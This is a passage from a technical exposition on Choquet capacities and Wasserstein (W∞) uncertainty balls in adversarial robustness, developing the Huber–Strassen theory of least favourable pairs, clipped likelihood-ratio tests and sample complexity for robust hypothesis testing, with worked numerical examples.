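For a fixed region A, the largest probability that any distribution in the W∞ ball around μ can give to A is μ(A⊕ε). Now let A vary, and write

v(A) = μ(A⊕ε).

This function gives every Borel set a number between 0 and 1, but it is not a probability measure. In the running example, with μ = N(−1, 1) and ε = 0.5, it gives [0, ∞) the value 0.309 and (−∞, 0) the value 0.933. The values sum to 1.242, although the two sets are disjoint and make up the whole line. The excess of 0.242 is the probability of [−0.5, 0.5), because the adversary can move any input in that interval to either side of 0.

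The theory of such functions began with a problem about electric charge. In *Theory of capacities*, Choquet (1954) asked whether approximating the Newtonian capacity of a Borel set from inside and from outside always gives the same value. To answer this, he proved an inequality relating the capacities of two sets to those of their union and intersection. Huber and Strassen later based their theory of robust tests on the same inequality.

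### Capacities, upper probabilities and cores

In the definition that Pydi and Jog use, a capacity is a function v from the Borel sets to [0, 1] with four properties:

- v(∅) = 0 and v(X) = 1.
- If A ⊆ B, then v(A) ≤ v(B).
- If sets Aₙ increase to A, then v(Aₙ) increases to v(A).
- If closed sets Fₙ decrease to F, then v(Fₙ) decreases to v(F).

On a finite space the last two properties hold automatically. A capacity is 2-alternating if, for all A and B,

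v(A∪B) + v(A∩B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

Equivalently, enlarging a target set by some set C helps the adversary less, the larger the target already is.

For a finite example, let μ put masses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the points 0, 1 and 2. Let ε = 1, and suppose the adversary can move mass only among these three points. Mass can then move between any two points except 0 and 2. So v({0}) = 0.8, v({2}) = 0.5, and every other non-empty set has the value 1. This capacity is 2-alternating. With A = {0} and B = {2}, for instance, the inequality is 1 + 0 ≤ 0.8 + 0.5.

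The upper probability v of an uncertainty set gives each event the largest probability that any distribution in the set gives it. It need not be 2-alternating, which would require v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B) for all events A and B. For example, let the set consist of two distributions on four points a, b, c and d. The first puts mass ½ on each of b and d, and the second puts mass ½ on each of a and c. Let A = {a, b} and B = {b, c}. Both distributions give each of these events probability ½, so the right side of the inequality is 1. The second distribution gives A ∪ B = {a, b, c} probability 1, and the first gives A ∩ B = {b} probability ½, so the left side is 1.5.

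The core of a capacity v consists of all probability distributions P with P(A) ≤ v(A) for every set A. In the three-point example, it contains the distributions that assign probability at most 0.8 to the point 0 and at most 0.5 to the point 2. The core can be larger than the original uncertainty set. For example, if the uncertainty set contains only the point masses at 0 and 1, its upper probability is 1 for every non-empty subset of {0, 1}, so the core contains every distribution on these two points.

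### The inequality for W∞

Pydi and Jog derive the 2-alternating inequality for v(A) = μ(A⊕ε) from two facts about expansions:

(A∪B)⊕ε = A⊕ε ∪ B⊕ε, and (A∩B)⊕ε ⊆ A⊕ε ∩ B⊕ε.

The first holds because a point can reach A∪B exactly when it can reach A or B. The second holds because a point that can reach a common element of A and B can reach both sets. The converse fails because, on the line with ε = 1, the point 1 can reach both {0} and {2}, which are disjoint.

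It follows that

v(A∪B) = μ(A⊕ε) + μ(B⊕ε) − μ(A⊕ε ∩ B⊕ε) ≤ v(A) + v(B) − v(A∩B).

The difference between the two sides is the probability of the inputs that can reach both A and B but not A∩B. The proof uses no property specific to R^d, so the inequality holds in every complete separable metric space. Continuity along increasing sets holds there too, because expansion also commutes with countable unions.

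The inequality follows from a general principle in Choquet's paper. If g is an alternating capacity, and a mapping of sets preserves unions and satisfies a continuity condition, then applying g after the mapping gives another alternating capacity. Expansion is such a mapping in R^d, and a probability is alternating because it satisfies the inequality with equality. Pydi and Jog contributed the connection with adversarial risk.

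### Where compact balls are needed

Continuity along decreasing closed sets depends on the space. Suppose closed sets Fₙ decrease to F, and x belongs to every Fₙ⊕ε. Then each Fₙ contains a point xₙ within ε of x. In R^d the closed ball of radius ε around x is compact, so some subsequence of the xₙ converges to a point x* in the ball. For every m, all xₙ with n ≥ m lie in the closed set Fₘ, so x* does too. Hence x* belongs to F, and x belongs to F⊕ε. The sets Fₙ⊕ε therefore decrease to F⊕ε, and v(Fₙ) decreases to v(F).

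This can fail in infinite dimensions. In the space of square-summable sequences, let eₙ be the sequence with 1 in position n and 0 elsewhere. Each eₙ is at distance 1 from the origin and √2 from all the others, so the sets Fₙ = {eₙ, eₙ₊₁, …} are closed, and they decrease to the empty set. If μ is the point mass at the origin and ε = 1, the adversary can reach every Fₙ, so v(Fₙ) = 1 for all n, while v(∅) = 0. Pydi and Jog restrict their capacity results to R^d and give the measurability of expansions as the reason. The lack of compactness is a separate obstacle, since all the expansions in this example are Borel sets.

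*On the Huber-Strassen Theorem* (Buja, 1986) describes the continuity condition as equivalent to weak compactness of the uncertainty set. In R^d, the W∞ ball is weakly compact because it is tight and contains its weak limits. It is tight because if a compact set K holds all but κ of μ's mass, the closed ε-expansion of K is also compact and holds all but at most κ of the mass of every distribution in the ball. Weak compactness can fail in the space of sequences, where the ball around the point mass at the origin contains the point masses at e₁, e₂, …, which have no convergent subsequence.

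Some classical uncertainty sets have a similar problem even on the real line. If an adversary can replace a share η of the data with anything, the worst-case probability of [n, ∞) never falls below η, although these sets decrease to the empty set. Buja solved this by changing to a compact topology with the same Borel sets. His argument requires that continuity fail only when the limit is the empty set. In the sequence example, continuity also fails for nonempty limits. If we add the point 5e₁ to every Fₙ, the sets decrease to {5e₁}, but v still drops from 1 to 0 at the limit. Buja's argument therefore does not apply to the W∞ capacity in infinite dimensions.

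### The W∞ ball is a core

The set definition of W∞ states that ν lies within ε of μ exactly when ν(A) ≤ μ(A^ε) for every Borel set A. This is a core condition. Apart from the type of expansion, it requires that ν give no event more than v does. Hence

the W∞ ball of radius ε around μ = the core of v.

The ball equals the core for either type of expansion. If ν is in the ball, the central identity gives ν(A) ≤ μ(A⊕ε), so ν is in the core. Conversely, if ν is in the core, then ν(A) ≤ μ(A⊕ε) ≤ μ(A^ε), so ν is in the ball. This argument works in every complete separable metric space, even where v is not continuous along decreasing closed sets.

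A W₁ ball need not be a core. On the real line, the W₁ ball of radius 1 around the point mass at 0 consists of the distributions with E|X| ≤ 1, and the worst-case probability of a set at distance t ≥ 1 from 0 is 1/t. The core of this upper probability contains the distribution with P(X ≥ t) = 1/t for all t ≥ 1. That distribution has an infinite mean, so it is outside the ball. The worst-case probabilities of all events therefore do not always determine a W₁ ball, although they do determine a W∞ ball.

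Several other uncertainty sets are cores as well. The table gives their upper probabilities for non-empty A.

| Uncertainty set | What the adversary can do | Worst-case probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Replace a random share η of the inputs with anything | (1 − η)μ(A) + η |
| Total variation | Move any share η of the mass anywhere | min(1, μ(A) + η) |
| Subtractive contamination | Delete a share η of the mass | min(1, μ(A)/(1 − η)) |
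| Lévy–Prokhorov | Move all mass by up to ε and a share ε anywhere | min(1, μ(A^ε) + ε) |
| W∞ | Move all mass by up to ε | μ(A⊕ε) |

In *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) derived explicit least favourable distributions for subtractive contamination. Huber had done so for contamination and total variation more than 60 years earlier.

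In the first three rows, the worst-case probability is a concave function of μ(A). Buja shows that concavity implies the 2-alternating inequality. Both μ(A) and μ(B) lie between μ(A∩B) and μ(A∪B), and the two pairs have the same sum, so the concave function's total over μ(A) and μ(B) is at least its total over μ(A∩B) and μ(A∪B). The W∞ capacity needs a separate proof because it also depends on where A lies. Under a normal distribution, for example, v is 1 for the set of rational numbers but less than 1 for a single point, although both sets have probability zero.

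### A worst-case distribution without a transport map

To construct a worst-case attack on A as a map, one must choose a destination for every input in a measurable way. A lemma in Huber and Strassen (1973), *Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities*, makes this choice unnecessary. By this lemma, for any 2-alternating capacity v and Borel set A, the core of v contains a distribution ν with ν(A) = v(A). Here the core is the W∞ ball, so ν is a worst-case distribution for A. Pydi and Jog use this argument in R^d.

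On a finite space, we can write ν down. List the points as x₁, …, xₙ, beginning with those of A. Let Sⱼ be the set of the first j points, with S₀ = ∅, and set

ν(xⱼ) = v(Sⱼ) − v(Sⱼ₋₁).

These masses are non-negative because v is monotone, and they sum to v(X) = 1. Adding up the first j of them gives ν(Sⱼ) = v(Sⱼ), so in particular ν(A) = v(A).

It remains to check that ν is in the core. Let B be any non-empty set, and let xⱼ be the point of B that comes last in the list. The union of B and Sⱼ₋₁ is Sⱼ, and their intersection is B without xⱼ. The 2-alternating inequality for these two sets gives

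ν(xⱼ) = v(Sⱼ) − v(Sⱼ₋₁) ≤ v(B) − v(B without xⱼ).

Now remove xⱼ from B and repeat the step until no points remain. Adding the inequalities gives ν(B) ≤ v(B).

In the three-point example, the order 0, 2, 1 gives masses of 0.8 at 0, 0.2 at 2 and none at 1. The order 2, 0, 1 gives 0.5 at 2 and 0.5 at 0. For a W∞ capacity, ν(xⱼ) is the mass of the inputs that can reach xⱼ but no earlier point, so the formula sends each input to the first point it can reach in the list.

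The same ν attains the upper probability on all the sets S₁ ⊂ S₂ ⊂ …. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021) rely on this property of 2-alternating capacities in their work on conditional probabilities. The capacity in the four-point example lacks it, because any distribution in its core that gives {b} probability ½ also gives {a, b, c} probability ½, although the upper probability of that set is 1.

Chains also help with infinite spaces. By Choquet's theorem on capacities, every Borel set A contains compact sets K₁ ⊆ K₂ ⊆ … with v(Kₙ) approaching v(A). If a distribution P in the core satisfies P(Kₙ) = v(Kₙ) for every n, then P(A) ≥ v(A). Since no distribution in the core exceeds v on any set, P(A) = v(A).

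This argument proves that a worst-case distribution exists but does not provide a map that produces it. Pydi and Jog point this out, and for this reason they do not include maps in their result for Lebesgue-measurable regions. (As the earlier counterexample shows, that result also needs an assumption such as a density for μ.)

### The Choquet integral

For an ordinary probability P and a non-negative loss φ, the expected loss equals the integral of P(φ > t) over all t ≥ 0. The Choquet integral replaces P with a capacity:

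∫ φ dv = the integral of v({φ > t}) over t from 0 to ∞.

For the W∞ capacity, v({φ > t}) is μ({φ > t}⊕ε), which equals μ(φ^ε > t), where φ^ε is again the worst loss within reach. Therefore

∫ φ dv = the integral of μ(φ^ε > t) over t = E_μ[φ^ε(X)],

which is the adversarial expected loss.

We can check this on the earlier example with inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, masses 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, losses 0, 1, 5 and 2, and ε = 1. For t between 0 and 1, the set {φ > t} is {1, 2, 3}, which every input can reach, so v is 1. For t between 1 and 2 the set is {2, 3}, and for t between 2 and 5 it is {2}. Only inputs 1, 2 and 3 can reach these sets, so v is 0.6 for both. The Choquet integral is 1·1 + 0.6·1 + 0.6·3 = 3.4, the same value as before.

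For any 2-alternating capacity v, the Choquet integral of a bounded loss φ is the largest expected loss over the core. The sets {φ > t} form a chain, so some distribution in the core attains v on all of them, and integrating over t gives the result. Without the 2-alternating property, the Choquet integral is still an upper bound, but it may exceed the largest expected loss. In the four-point example, let the loss be 2 at b, 1 at a and c, and 0 at d. The Choquet integral is 1 + ½ = 1.5, but both distributions have expected loss 1.

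Wasserman and Kadane (1990), in *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities*, found that the 2-alternating condition also matters in Bayesian statistics. They bounded the posterior probability of an event over a set of priors by an expression in two Choquet integrals. For weakly compact sets of priors that are closed under majorisation, the bound is exact if and only if the upper prior probability is 2-alternating.

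### Random balls and belief functions

An input x belongs to A⊕ε exactly when the closed ball of radius ε around x meets A. If X follows μ, then

v(A) = P(the ball around X meets A).

The ball is a random set, and v is its hitting probability. This gives stronger inequalities than the 2-alternating one. For three sets,

v(A∩B∩C) ≤ v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(A∪B) − v(A∪C) − v(B∪C) + v(A∪B∪C).

By inclusion–exclusion, the right side is the probability that the ball meets all three sets. The left side is the probability that it meets their intersection, which is no larger, because a ball that meets the intersection meets all three sets. The same argument works for any number of sets, so v is alternating of every order.

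Not all 2-alternating capacities have this property. Suppose an adversary can delete a third of the mass from three equally likely points. The worst-case probability is then ½ for a single point and 1 for a pair. This capacity is 2-alternating, but for the three single points the left side above is 0 and the right side is 1.5 − 3 + 1 = −0.5, so no random set has these hitting probabilities.

The smallest probability that a distribution in the W∞ ball can give to A is

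1 − v(Aᶜ) = P(the ball around X lies inside A).

Functions of this form are belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer introduced to measure how far evidence supports a claim when the evidence fits several possibilities. A growing machine-learning literature uses them. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, a 2025 paper in this literature, lists belief functions, random sets and upper probabilities among the field's models and notes that many of the models are Choquet capacities. In the running example, the belief function's value on (−∞, 0) is 0.691, which is the share of class-0 inputs that the classifier labels correctly whatever the adversary does.

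Maccheroni and Marinacci (2005), in *A Strong Law of Large Numbers for Capacities*, proved that long-run averages stay between the lower and upper Choquet integrals under suitable conditions. For the W∞ adversary, the ordinary law of large numbers is enough to prove this, because the loss at a moved input lies between the smallest and largest losses the adversary can reach from the original input. If the adversary attacks a long stream of independent class-0 inputs in the running example, the error rate eventually lies between 0.067 and 0.309, apart from small fluctuations.

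Kaido and Zhang (2019), in *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models*, study the same structure in economic models where an unobserved variable u determines a set G(u) of possible outcomes and an unknown selection mechanism picks one. In the adversarial problem, u is the clean input, G(u) is the ball around it, and the adversary is the selection mechanism. A distribution of outcomes is compatible with the model exactly when it gives every event A at least the probability that G(u) lies inside A, which is again the core condition.

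One of their examples is a game in which two firms decide whether to enter a market. Suppose each firm's profit from entering alone is uniform on [−1, 1], independently of the other's, and competition lowers both profits by 0.5. If both profits from entering alone lie between 0 and 0.5, exactly one firm enters, but the theory does not determine which. This case has probability 0.0625, so the probability that only firm 1 enters can be anything from 0.3125 to 0.375. Regardless of how the single entrant is selected, both firms enter with probability 0.0625, compared with 0.25 if competition had no effect on profits, so the data can distinguish the two hypotheses.

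Kaido and Zhang use Huber and Strassen's theory to construct tests that control the type I error under every selection mechanism and maximise the smallest power that any mechanism allows. In their simulations, these tests kept their size when the selections were dependent, while a likelihood ratio test calibrated for independent selections could reject a true hypothesis far too often. The computations can require a constraint for every subset of outcomes, which is practical for a game with four outcomes but not for images.

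### A W₁ ball for which the inequality fails

On the real line, let μ put mass ½ on each of 0 and 5, and consider the W₁ ball of radius 1 around μ. The adversary can move mass as long as the total of mass times distance moved is at most 1. Let A = {0, 1} and B = {1, 7}.

- **A = {0, 1}:** The mass at 0 is already in A. Moving mass from 5 to 1 costs 4 per unit, so the budget pays for 0.25. The worst-case probability is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.
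- **B = {1, 7}:** Moving all the mass at 0 to 1 costs 0.5. The remaining 0.5 pays for moving 0.25 from 5 to 7, at a cost of 2 per unit. The worst-case probability is again 0.75.
- **A∪B = {0, 1, 7}:** The mass at 0 can stay where it is, and moving all the mass at 5 to 7 costs exactly 1. The worst-case probability is 1.
- **A∩B = {1}:** Moving all the mass at 0 to 1 costs 0.5. The remaining 0.5 pays for moving 0.125 from 5 to 1. The worst-case probability is 0.625.

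The adversary cannot exceed these four values, because they equal the upper bounds given by the dual formula for W₁ with λ = ¼ for A and A∩B, and λ = ½ for B and A∪B.

The 2-alternating inequality would require 1 + 0.625 ≤ 0.75 + 0.75, but 1.625 > 1.5. It fails because the distance a W₁ adversary can move mass depends on the target set, whereas a W∞ adversary can always move mass up to ε. To give {1} probability 0.625, the W₁ adversary must use the whole budget, which leaves 0.375 of the mass at 5, outside A∪B. So no distribution in the ball attains the worst case for both A∩B and A∪B.

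The Choquet integral then overstates the risk. If the loss is 1 at the points 0 and 7, 2 at the point 1, and 0 elsewhere, the Choquet integral is 1 + 0.625 = 1.625. The largest expected loss over the W₁ ball is 1.25, which the adversary reaches by moving all the mass from 0 to the point 1 and a mass of 0.25 from 5 to 7.

Huber and Strassen's testing theorem therefore does not cover this ball, and their condition is hard to avoid. Bednarski (1982) proved a converse, that a 2-alternating capacity generates the uncertainty set whenever least informative pairs exist (roughly, pairs of distributions that are hardest for any test to tell apart). *The necessity of strongly subadditive capacities for Neyman-Pearson minimax tests* (1988) gives another converse for weakly compact sets. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) note in *Minimax Robust Detection* that minimax tests can still exist without such a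 capacity, but their least favourable distributions may then depend on the threshold or the sample size. For Wasserstein balls around observed samples, *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) computes least favourable distributions by solving an optimisation problem instead.

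## Robust hypothesis tests and least favourable pairs

Peter Huber founded the theory of robust tests in 1965 to deal with faulty data. To decide between two distributions, p₀ and p₁, from independent observations, the best test multiplies the likelihood ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x) of the observations and compares the product with a threshold. One extreme observation can decide the outcome. In the running example, with p₀ = N(−1, 1) and p₁ = N(1, 1), the ratio is exp(2x), so it takes twenty observations at −1 to cancel one faulty reading at 20.

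### Huber's two neighbourhoods

Huber replaced each of the two distributions by a set of distributions near it. The contamination neighbourhood of p contains all mixtures

(1 − η)p + ηH,

where H can be any distribution. An observation is sound with probability 1 − η and can otherwise be anything. The total variation neighbourhood contains every distribution that changes the probability of each event by at most η, so it includes the contamination neighbourhood. As before, the upper probabilities for non-empty A are (1 − η)p(A) + η and min(1, p(A) + η), and both are 2-alternating.

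If the neighbourhoods of p₀ and p₁ overlap, the same distribution may be true under both hypotheses, and no test can guarantee better results than guessing. Total variation neighbourhoods overlap once η reaches half of TV(p₀, p₁). A distribution in both contamination neighbourhoods must have a density of at least (1 − η)·max(p₀, p₁). This bound integrates to (1 − η)(1 + TV), which cannot exceed 1, so these neighbourhoods overlap once η reaches TV/(1 + TV). In the running example, the limits are 0.34 for total variation and 0.41 for contamination. Fauß and colleagues compare these limits with the breakdown point of an estimator, but note that they depend on p₀ and p₁, not on the choice of test.

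### Why the best test clips the likelihood ratio

Let v₀ and v₁ be the upper probabilities of the two neighbourhoods. For a single observation and a threshold t, the best region A minimises

t·v₀(A) + v₁(Aᶜ),

the weighted sum of the worst-case type I and type II errors. Under contamination, every region other than the empty set and the whole space costs

(1 − η)[t·p₀(A) + p₁(Aᶜ)] + η(1 + t).

The last term is the same for all these regions, so the best region is still the set where p₁/p₀ exceeds t. Constant answers avoid part of this added risk. A test that always answers 0 has risk 1, and one that always answers 1 has risk t. Always answering 0 is therefore best when t is above some threshold c″, even if the observation has a very large likelihood ratio, and always answering 1 is best when t is below some c′. The robust test thus replaces every ratio above c″ by c″ and every ratio below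 c′ by c′.

For example, let p₀ put masses 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 on the points 1, 2, 3 and 4, and let p₁ put the same masses on them in reverse order. The likelihood ratios p₁/p₀ are 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 10. With η = 0.1, the candidate regions compare as follows.

| Region A | Worst type I error | Worst type II error | Best for t |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1 | 0 | below 0.32 |
| {2, 3, 4} | 0.55 | 0.145 | 0.32 to 0.5 |
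| {3, 4} | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.5 to 2 |
| {4} | 0.145 | 0.55 | 2 to 3.10 |
| none | 0 | 1 | above 3.10 |

As t rises, the points leave the best region at t = 0.32, 0.5, 2 and 3.10, which are the clipped ratios. The same calculation for total variation neighbourhoods gives 0.375, 0.5, 2 and 2.67.

Clipping can change the decision when there are several observations. Suppose the sample contains the point 2 three times and the point 4 once. The product of the unclipped likelihood ratios is 0.5³ × 10 = 1.25, which favours p₁, while the clipped product is 0.39, which favours p₀.

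In the running example with η = 0.1, the likelihood ratio is clipped at about 3.97, so any observation above 0.69 is treated as 0.69. With ten observations and a threshold of 1, an adversary who makes the contaminated observations very large causes the ordinary test to err whenever there is at least one outlier, and the probability of that is 0.65. The clipped test has a worst-case error of only about 0.03.

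Clipping also discards some information. In the four-point example with three observations, it lowers the worst-case error only from 0.198 to 0.191, but raises the error on clean data from 0.084 to 0.104. Clipping is most useful when the likelihood ratio is unbounded.

### Least favourable pairs

The clipped ratio is itself the likelihood ratio of two distributions, one from each neighbourhood. In the four-point example they are:

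| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.145 |
| q₁ | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| q₁/q₀ | 0.32 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.10 |

The adversary obtains q₀ by keeping 90% of p₀ and putting the remaining 10% on the point 4, where an observation looks most like one from p₁. In the running example, the outliers only need to lie above 0.69. Fauß and colleagues point out that the worst outliers for a test are therefore values that look like observations from the other hypothesis, rather than the extreme values that are often worst in estimation.

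In general, let 𝒫₀ and 𝒫₁ be the two uncertainty sets. A pair q₀ in 𝒫₀ and q₁ in 𝒫₁ with likelihood ratio π = q₁/q₀ is least favourable if

q₀(π > t) ≥ P₀(π > t) and q₁(π ≤ t) ≥ P₁(π ≤ t)

for every threshold t, every P₀ in 𝒫₀ and every P₁ in 𝒫₁. This property is called stochastic dominance. Among all distributions in 𝒫₀, q₀ makes large values of π most likely, and among those in 𝒫₁, q₁ makes small values most likely.

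For one observation, the two inequalities mean that the test based on π has its largest error probabilities under q₀ and q₁. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test lowers one of these without raising the other. Since q₀ and q₁ are among the possible distributions, no test has a better worst case. This holds at every threshold, with a random choice at ties if necessary.

The argument extends to any number of independent observations. Under any P₀ in 𝒫₀, ln π(X) is stochastically no larger than under q₀, so we can generate both versions of each observation together in such a way that the value of ln π under P₀ never exceeds the value under q₀. The same then holds for the sum over all observations, so the probability that the sum exceeds a given threshold is greatest under q₀. The same reasoning with the inequalities reversed applies to q₁. The result still holds if the adversary uses a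 different distribution for each observation and lets it depend on earlier ones, as long as each conditional distribution stays in the uncertainty set.

### The Huber–Strassen theorem

Huber found his pairs by explicit calculation. In 1973, Huber and Strassen proved that such pairs exist for a whole class of uncertainty sets. Let v₀ and v₁ be 2-alternating capacities on a complete separable metric space, with the continuity properties listed in the previous section, and let 𝒫₀ and 𝒫₁ be their cores. Then 𝒫₀ and 𝒫₁ contain a least favourable pair. (Contamination neighbourhoods on the whole real line lack one of the continuity properties, but Buja's change of topology covers them.)

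The proof starts from the minimisation that produced the clipped ratio. Write

w_t(A) = t·v₀(A) + v₁(Aᶜ),

and suppose that A minimises w_t and B minimises w_s, where s < t. The 2-alternating inequalities for v₀ and v₁, together with v₀(A∩B) ≤ v₀(A), give

w_t(A∩B) + w_s(A∪B) ≤ w_t(A) + w_s(B).

Neither term on the left can be below the corresponding minimum, so A∩B also minimises w_t and A∪B also minimises w_s. We can therefore choose minimisers A_t that only shrink as t grows. We define π(x) as the value of t at which x leaves A_t.

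We still need two distributions whose likelihood ratio is π. On a finite space, let D be the set of points that drop out at t. The regions A_t and A_t∪D both minimise w_t. For any part B of D, let

f(B) = t·[v₀(A_t∪B) − v₀(A_t)]

be the cost of adding B to A_t, and let

g(B) = v₁(A_tᶜ) − v₁(A_tᶜ without B)

be the saving. The saving cannot exceed the cost, because otherwise A_t∪B would be better than A_t. For B = D the two are equal. Since f satisfies the 2-alternating inequality and g satisfies the reverse inequality, a separation theorem provides a measure m on D with g ≤ m ≤ f. Set q₁ = m and q₀ = m/t on D. Their ratio on D is then exactly t, and the argument that placed worst-case distributions in the core places q₀ and q₁ in 𝒫₀ and 𝒫₁. (Points where π is zero or infinite need separate treatment.)

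In the four-point example, D is always a single point. For the point 4, the cost is 3.10 × 0.145 = 0.45 and the saving is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, so the point has mass 0.45 under q₁ and 0.145 under q₀. On infinite spaces, Huber and Strassen use the continuity properties to show that the minimising regions exist.

### The two most similar distributions

A least favourable pair is also the most similar pair that the two sets contain, by a large family of measures. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence between q₁ and q₀ is

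D_f(q₁‖q₀) = ∫ f(q₁/q₀)·q₀ dx.

The function f(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, f(r) = ½|r − 1| gives total variation, and f(r) = (√r − 1)² gives the squared Hellinger distance ∫(√q₁ − √q₀)² dx.

To see the link with testing, let e(t) be the smallest value of t·q₀(A) + q₁(Aᶜ) over all regions A. A test that ignores the observation can do no better than min(1, t). For twice differentiable f,

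D_f(q₁‖q₀) = ∫ f″(t)·[min(1, t) − e(t)] dt, with t running from 0 to ∞.

An f-divergence thus adds up, over all thresholds t, how much the observation improves on guessing, with weights f″(t) that are non-negative because f is convex. A least favourable pair has the largest e(t) at every threshold, so it minimises every f-divergence.

Huber and Strassen also proved the converse, that a pair which minimises every f-divergence with twice differentiable f is least favourable. Fauß and Zoubir (2015), in *Old Bands, New Tracks*, proposed checking instead that the pair maximises e(t) at every threshold, which is usually easier. They applied this criterion to density bands, sets of distributions whose densities lie between two given bounds. Each density in the pair is a multiple of the other, clipped to stay within its own band. One can compute the pair by adjusting the two densities in turn until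 they stop changing.

### Sets without a least favourable pair

A particular pair of uncertainty sets may have a least favourable pair even if the upper probabilities are not 2-alternating. The condition becomes necessary if we require a pair against every alternative. Suppose q₀ attains the upper probability v₀ on both A∩B and A∪B. Then

v₀(A∪B) + v₀(A∩B) = q₀(A) + q₀(B) ≤ v₀(A) + v₀(B).

A least favourable q₀ attains v₀ on all the nested sets {π > t}. If a least favourable pair exists for enough different alternatives, every nested pair of events appears among these sets for some alternative, so v₀ must satisfy the 2-alternating inequality for all events. The converses by Bednarski and others make this precise.

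Being 2-alternating is not sufficient if the uncertainty set is smaller than the core. For example, let p be uniform on the points 1, 2 and 3, and take the Hellinger ball of all distributions whose squared Hellinger distance from p is at most 0.04. The largest probability that any distribution in the ball gives to {3} is 0.530, and the largest for {2, 3} is 0.837. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, only one distribution in the ball attains 0.530 on {3}. It multiplies p by one constant on {3} and by another on {1, 2}, so it gives {2, 3} a probability of only 0.765. Therefore no distribution in the ball maximises the probability of both events, and no least favourable pair can have both events among its sets {π > t}.

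The upper probability of this ball is a concave function of p(A) and hence 2-alternating. However, its core is larger than the ball, since it also contains the distribution with masses 0.163, 0.307 and 0.530, whose squared distance from p is 0.054. The Huber–Strassen theorem therefore provides a test that is robust over the whole core, and this test is more cautious than the ball requires. The W∞ ball does not have this problem because it equals its core.

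Fauß and colleagues report that balls in the Kullback–Leibler and χ² divergences generally have no least favourable pair either. For one observation and one fixed threshold, a worst pair does exist, and they construct a density band with the same pair. The resulting test may censor the data, giving all observations in some region a ratio of 1. The answer it gives there can matter a great deal. In one example, the type I error is about 12.5% if the test answers 0 at this ratio and about 50.7% if it answers 1.

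When no pair works for every sample size, one can still look for the test that is best for very large samples. For two distributions q₀ and q₁, each further observation multiplies the error by roughly the smallest value of ∫ q₁ᵘq₀¹⁻ᵘ dx over u between 0 and 1. In the four-point example, this factor is 0.74 for p₀ and p₁ but 0.89 for the least favourable pair. Gül (2026), in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test*, finds the pairs with the largest factor for Kullback–Leibler and related balls. He also proves that an earlier test by Dabak and Johnson for Kullback–Leibler balls does not have the best worst-case rate.

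*From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026) connects this large-sample problem to the finite-sample one. If a robust test of Huber's kind exists for a single observation, it exists for every sample size, and its least favourable pair also solves the large-sample problem. So if such a test exists and the large-sample solution is unique, solving the large-sample problem gives the finite-sample test. Gül uses this result to extend Huber's formulas to total variation neighbourhoods of different sizes around p₀ and p₁.

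### Tests with W₁ uncertainty sets

For W₁ balls around two observed samples, Gao, Xie, Xie and Xu proposed in 2018 to find the worst pair by convex optimisation.

The problem has a finite form because a least favourable pair can be supported on the observed points. Suppose we observe one point from each class, 0 for class 0 and 1 for class 1, and both balls have radius 0.1. The adversary can create an overlap of 0.2 by moving a share of 0.2 of each class to ½, which puts each class at a distance of 0.2 × ½ = 0.1 from its sample. Alternatively, it can move a share of 0.1 from 0 to 1 in class 0 and from 1 to 0 in class 1. This gives the same distance and overlap but uses only observed points. With equal priors, the lowest worst-case error is 0.1 in both cases.

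A pair found in this way may depend on the threshold and the number of observations, unlike a least favourable pair in Huber's sense. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, mention later work that makes similar trade-offs with other sets, based on Sinkhorn distances (a smoothed form of optimal transport), kernel distances and moment constraints.

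### How many observations a robust test needs

For a least favourable pair (q₀, q₁) with squared Hellinger distance H², keeping the sum of the two worst-case errors below 0.1 takes 1/H² observations, up to a constant factor. In the four-point example, contamination lowers H² from 0.519 to 0.215, so the test needs roughly 2.4 times as many observations.

Vallinayagam and colleagues show that this number can change abruptly with η. They take two distributions on three symbols,

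p = (½ − 10a, ½ + 8a, 2a) and q = (½, ½, 0),

with a small. The third symbol is rare, but it proves that the data came from p and contributes 2a to H². The other two symbols contribute only about 82a². With total variation neighbourhoods of size η = a, the adversary can give the third symbol probability a under both hypotheses, which makes it worthless and leaves H² at about 64a². With η = 0.9a, the probabilities are 1.1a and 0.9a, and the symbol still carries some information. For a equal to one in a million, 1/H² is about 16 billion at η = a and about 100 million at η = 0.9a. Reducing the contamination by a tenth makes the test about 160 times cheaper.

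An accurate value of η is therefore important. If the statistician assumes a when the true level is 0.9a, the test remains valid but uses far more data than necessary. The opposite mistake is worse. A test designed for 0.9a counts each occurrence of the third symbol as evidence for p, but if the true level is a, the adversary can make this symbol equally common under q. The false evidence then outweighs the small amount of genuine evidence from the other two symbols, so the probability that the test chooses p when q is true tends to 1 as the sample grows.

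Vallinayagam and colleagues prove two limits on such jumps. The required sample size changes by at most a constant factor if contamination is below one ninth of the clean H², or if η changes by order η² while the neighbourhoods are well short of overlapping. They also find that different adversaries are equally powerful up to a rescaling of η. For example, testing under total variation at level η requires at most a constant times as many observations as testing under contamination at level 2η.

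The same holds for an adaptive adversary, who sees the whole data set before choosing what to corrupt. For any fixed δ > 0, the number of observations needed against an adaptive adversary at level η lies, up to constant factors, between the numbers needed against a non-adaptive one at levels (1 − δ)η and (1 + δ)η. Because of the jumps, even this small difference in level can matter in some cases.

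### Tests under continuous monitoring

A statistician may want to stop collecting data once the evidence is strong enough, instead of fixing the number of observations in advance. Huber's 1965 paper included a sequential test that stops when the product of clipped ratios leaves a given interval. Saha and Ramdas point out that the paper did not explain how to choose the interval for a required type I error α.

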